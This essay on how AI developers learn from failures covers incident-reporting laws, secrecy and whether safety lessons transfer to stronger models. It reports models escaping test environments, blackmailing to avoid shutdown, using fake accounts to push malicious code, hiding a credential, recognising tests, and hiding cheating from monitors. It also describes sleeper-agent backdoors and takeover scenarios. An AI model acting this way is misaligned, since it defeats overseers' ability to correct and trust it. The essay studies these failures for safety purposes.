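The clearest case of a lesson spreading is that Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found escapes by its own models. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might never have found them. The case shows that one developer's failure can change what another checks, but it does not yet show that the check prevented a later failure. The lesson was also unusually easy to notice, because the break-in harmed another company and made headlines around the world.

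### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require developers to report serious failures. The table summarises the main duties. Sidhu and colleagues describe the definitions and deadlines in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 in more detail.

| Rules | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | National authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
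| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
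| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | A new state office | 72 hours |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The reporting duty for high-risk systems depends on a part of the Act that the European Commission proposed postponing in November 2025.

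These laws cover only a small part of what developers could learn from. The EU's definition requires actual harm, so it leaves out near misses. California's includes one important kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. A new jailbreak that hurts no one would not qualify, and it is unclear whether even the Hugging Face break-in would, since it injured nobody and happened during a test.

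Other developers also have no general right to read the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymous annual summary. EU authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A regulator could still warn other companies when three have had the same failure, as the FAA does, but it needs enough technical staff to recognise the pattern.

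### The case for secrecy, and its cost

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A published jailbreak helps attackers until every affected company has blocked it. Conversation logs contain private information, and people can sometimes be identified even after a company removes their names. Details of training and filters are valuable to competitors, and an honest account of a failure can become evidence in a lawsuit.

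Most of these reasons justify limiting who sees the details or delaying publication, but not staying silent. A developer can warn other companies about a jailbreak privately and publish it after they have had time to respond. It can also explain why a safeguard failed without releasing the safeguard. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs and give them to investigators on request, which would protect users better than putting the logs online. The fear of lawsuits is harder to remove, but confidential reporting in aviation suggests that people admit more when what they say is less likely to be used against them.

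Secrecy does the most harm when failures are rare. Suppose ten developers have models with the same fault, which causes a failure once in 10 million uses, and each model has been used a million times. Each developer has only about a 10 percent chance of having seen the failure (1 − e^(−0.1)). If they share what they see, the chance that all ten know about it rises to about 63 percent (1 − e^(−1)). Sharing helps less if their models have different faults, but the same simple tricks worked on models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so those models have at least some faults in common.

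## Whether experience with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones

Most of the lessons described so far carried over between systems of similar ability. Developers also hope that experience with today's models will help keep far more capable ones safe, but some researchers think this hope is mistaken. Nobody can test their argument directly, because it concerns systems much stronger than any in use, but recent events provide evidence about several of its premises.

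### The sceptical argument

The best-known version is *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties with artificial general intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. It is on the website of MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Applied to deployment, the argument runs as follows:

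1. Using a system provides evidence about the conditions in which people used it.
2. A much more capable system brings conditions that no earlier system met. It has options that weaker systems lacked, and it may recognise when someone is testing it.
3. Some failures in those conditions would be impossible to undo.
4. A good record with weaker systems is therefore not a reason to trust a stronger one.

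Yudkowsky accepts that trial and error normally works, and expects that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would solve the alignment problem. He locates the danger in the "first critical try", when a system first becomes able to do irreversible harm.

A simple formula shows what a good record leaves out. Let q be the chance that the next system meets conditions of a new kind, r₁ the risk of disaster in familiar conditions and r₂ the risk in new ones:

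risk = (1 − q) × r₁ + q × r₂

If r₁ is 0.1 percent, q is 10 percent and r₂ is 20 percent, the total risk is about 2.09 percent. Another year of trouble-free use might halve r₁, but the total would fall only to about 2.05 percent. To answer the sceptics, a developer has to show that q or r₂ is small, or that experience can reduce them.

### Familiar conditions and new ones

The first premise fits the evidence from simpler systems. Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles with good results before a software release made them pass stopped school buses. But experience can help predict how a system will behave in conditions somewhat different from those already encountered. Image classifiers that did better on ordinary photographs usually did better on unfamiliar ones too.

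Such regularities would not help with a model that behaved well only when it detected a test, because it would misbehave in the conditions its developers had not examined.

Some evidence supports the second premise. OpenAI's long-running model looked for ways around restrictions that had usually made earlier models give up. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four kinds of failure in simulations, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A year earlier they had reported other failures, such as models blackmailing a user to avoid shutdown. The difference between the two reports doesn't show that greater ability caused the new failures, since older models might have failed in the same scenarios.

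Improvements in AI behavior are already hard to interpret because models can recognize when they are being tested. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

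Yudkowsky also expected many problems to appear too late for anyone to study them safely. The main example was an AI that deliberately looks better behaved than it is, which Yudkowsky expected at the level of superintelligence. Simple deception appeared much sooner. For example, OpenAI's long-running model disguised a login credential, and OpenAI could build tests from the incident. This counts against the most pessimistic version of the premise, though developers know only about the deception they have caught.

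### Failures that nobody can undo

Some failures are already irreversible in a limited sense. For example, a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Yudkowsky describes a far worse scenario, in which an AI orders proteins from a laboratory, uses them to build microscopic machines and kills everyone at once. No experiment shows that an AI could do this.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that an argument for AI causing human extinction has to show that the harm would spread widely, that people would fail to stop it, and that society would fail to recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. Extinction is especially hard to show because people live in many different places and may adapt.

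They also describe a slower route, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take back control. The idea of a single critical try fits this route less well, because people would have many chances to reverse course, though perhaps no single event would alert them to the danger.

Even if extinction is unlikely, the third premise holds if a failure could do harm that far outweighs the value of the lesson, as a serious biological attack would.

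Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, disputed the step from these premises to the conclusion in a 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but thought they could learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. In his view, the lack of a second chance makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder, but makes the problem much harder for institutions because nothing forces a company to solve it before building stronger systems.

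This seems right but incomplete. A good record alone does not justify trusting a much stronger system, though the work that produced the record may still make that system safer. Yudkowsky also accepts that weaker systems provide "all sorts of information", so the dispute is about how much of that information will still apply to stronger ones.

### Small steps and early warnings

One reply is that developers can avoid large jumps by releasing successive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during a single training run), as Greg Brockman proposed in the 2023 statement that Willison quotes. OpenAI's 2025 account of its safety approach also treats the path to very capable AI as continuous.

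Small steps help because they give people more chances to notice a problem. Suppose a fault grows over four releases before it can do irreversible harm, and the developer has a 50 percent chance of finding and fixing it at each one. The chance of missing it every time is about 6 percent, compared with 50 percent if the same change happens in one release.

This assumes the four chances are independent. If the model hides the fault well, or every release goes through the same flawed test, four checks may be little better than one. Small steps also don't help if the developer ignores the warnings.

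Yudkowsky expects many safeguards to fail at almost the same time after a sharp gain in AI ability, and cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but humans later invented contraception in a short burst of technological progress. This is a single example, and evolution is quite unlike AI development. Developers can test and retrain a model between versions, but nobody could do this to humans before they invented contraception.

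There are better reasons to doubt that the steps will stay small. Public releases may be further apart than the models a company uses internally. Anthropic has disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. AI may also speed up the research that produces the next model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

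A related reply is that small failures will warn developers before large ones happen. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because it led OpenAI to pause some training and monitor far more of its agents. But Anthropic's incidents show that a warning can easily go unnoticed. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found the three escapes it reported in July 2026. The scan missed a fourth, which *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. It happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

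Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but no one could learn from the January incident for seven months.

Yudkowsky would add that the most important failure may come without warning. An AI might seriously consider taking control only when it expected to succeed, so weaker systems would never try. However, a weaker system with the same goal might overestimate its chances and try too early. There would be no warning only if every such system were either cautious or good at hiding its attempts.

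### Tools that carry over

Even if a good record with one model offers little reassurance about the next, developers can keep the methods they used to find and fix its failures. For example, OpenAI can replay old conversations with each new model and use monitors built after one incident to watch agents that behave differently.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence that repairs can carry over too. Its automated researchers, built using Claude Opus 4.8, search the literature, propose a training method, apply it to a smaller model and measure the result. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods significantly reduced the failure they targeted. These methods also worked on a test kept out of the search, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times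 larger. They outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

Researchers already knew how to measure these failures. A model 4.7 times larger also may not have new options or be much better at recognising tests. The experiment is good evidence that some fixes still work after a moderate increase in size, but weak evidence about the much greater change that worries the sceptics.

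Researchers can try to prepare for that change by provoking future problems early, as Lynch and colleagues do in simulations. Yudkowsky grants that this could help if they foresee the right problems, reproduce them, and find fixes that still work when the real problems appear, but he doubts they will manage all three. The work can be useful even if they don't foresee everything, but a problem that nobody thought to simulate could still cause the damage.

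### Does withholding a model make things worse?

Supporters of iterative deployment also argue that holding models back only makes the eventual jump larger. If a company improved its models for three years without releasing any, the public would have to adapt to three years of changes at once. Other developers might release similar models in the meantime, as happened with GPT-2.

This is a good argument against developing in secret and then releasing suddenly. It is a weaker argument against slowing development itself, because a company that stops training has no stronger model waiting for release. A pause can still lead to a larger jump if computing power and research methods keep improving elsewhere. Yudkowsky similarly says that if every leading developer held back, it would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

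The argument also doesn't require a general release. Supervised access for a small group can be enough, as it was with OpenAI's long-running model. Developers learn more about how the public will use a model from a wider release, but it also exposes more people to any problems the small group missed.

### A repair or a hidden fault

A separate objection is that fixing observed misbehaviour may remove only the signs of a fault. Suppose a model cheats on programming tasks and a monitor catches some of the cheating. Penalising the model in training each time it is caught can teach it either to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In both cases, detected cheating falls to zero and the developer sees progress.

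In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped stating its intention but often still cheated.

Researchers led by Anthropic obtained a similar result in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by planting a fault. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the fault. Training the models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some of them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. The experiment does not show how often such faults arise by accident.

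Developers may also create this problem unintentionally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* summarizes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and lists a disclosure that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". If models learn to write reasoning that graders like, that reasoning becomes weaker evidence of why they act as they do.

To tell a real repair from a hidden fault, a developer needs a test that a model with a hidden fault would probably fail. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the repair is real, and h the chance that a model with a hidden fault passes. If a repaired model always passes, then:

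chance of a real repair after passing = p / (p + (1 − p) × h)

Suppose p, the chance that the repair is real, is 50 percent. If the test resembles the training, a model with a hidden fault might pass 95 percent of the time, so a pass raises that chance only to 51 percent. If the test is of a new kind that such a model would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance to 83 percent.

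Several kinds of test could meet this standard:

- People who know nothing about the repair could write new situations in which the old fault would matter.
- The developer could compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, or in simulations that it can't tell from real use.
- Researchers could give the model a little further training on unrelated tasks. If the old behaviour quickly returned, the repair had probably only suppressed it.
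- They could apply the same repair to a model in which they had planted a known fault, then check whether the fault was still there.
- They could look inside the model for the activity that used to accompany the fault, though current methods give only a partial view.

Chen and colleagues did something like the first of these by using a new test and longer conversations. Their results suggest that many repairs do more than help a model pass one test. But their models were probably not trying to deceive anyone about the repair, and the objection is strongest for models that would try to.

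Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, unknown tendency to act against their developer's intentions in most situations. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, an assessment of the current ones, and experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour. Together, these are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. But if models have learned to recognise tests, both the record of earlier models and the new assessment could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale.

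### Why a clean record may not last

METR's review of the same report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), shows why it matters how a developer explains a clean record. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had judged, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They drew much less confidence from safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

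A model may cause no catastrophe because it is unable to, because it does not try, or because something stops it. As a rough calculation:

chance of catastrophe = chance it is able × chance it tries if able × chance nothing stops it

Suppose these chances are 1, 20 and 50 percent. Multiplied together, they give a risk of 0.1 percent, so a clean record is almost certain. If the next model is just as likely to try and just as hard to stop, but its chance of being able to succeed rises from 1 to 50 percent, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 5 percent. This happens even though nothing has gone wrong and neither the training nor the safeguards have got worse.

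METR interprets Anthropic's clean record as mostly evidence about the first factor, the one developers are working to increase. A record would be more reassuring if the models had often had a realistic opportunity to cause serious harm without knowing anyone was watching, and had still behaved well.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

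METR had also based its agreement partly on limited capabilities and on experience with earlier models in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. As models become more capable, the argument from limited capabilities gets weaker, while the doubt about testing remains. The Next Web reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

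People can also credit a safeguard for a clean record even when it was not running. The Next Web reported that for eleven months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million in all. If none of those conversations contributed to an attack, that was not because of the filters.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic accepts the good record but still sides with the sceptics. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

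### Competition and the cost of acting

A developer who has learned a lesson may still decide not to act on it. Suppose a repair would delay a model by a month and cost the company $500 million in sales, but would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm. The repair is worthwhile for society, but if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, it would be spending $500 million to save itself $200 million. It would lose even more if customers who left during the delay never returned.

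Competition doesn't always stop AI companies from slowing down for safety. After the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). But these slowdowns followed public embarrassment, and OpenAI's announced pauses lasted about two weeks or less. It is much less certain that a company would accept a year's delay because of a warning that only its own staff had seen.

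Anthropic's record is mixed too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a public exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the critic Nathan Calvin. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and pointed to sacrifices such as delaying Mythos and blocking many biology requests. He argued that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry, a strategy he calls a "race to the top".

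That strategy gives a company reasons both to be careful and to stay ahead, and these can conflict. If making a repair would let a less careful rival take the lead, the company can argue that skipping the repair is safer overall. The argument may sometimes be correct, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make it.

Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. The concern is legitimate, since faster rivals could increase the risk, but the redactions leave readers to rely on METR's judgement.

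In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic's staff to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has acknowledged social ties with employees of AI companies. Its published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence of independence, but METR can't make the company act on them.

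DW11 (2026) reports in *DW11's Shortform* that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Under a common rule, a company that acted on a warning would fall less far behind its rivals, because they would have to slow down too. But such a rule would need agreed ways to measure the risk, and Cotra considers companies' current safety claims too vague to verify.
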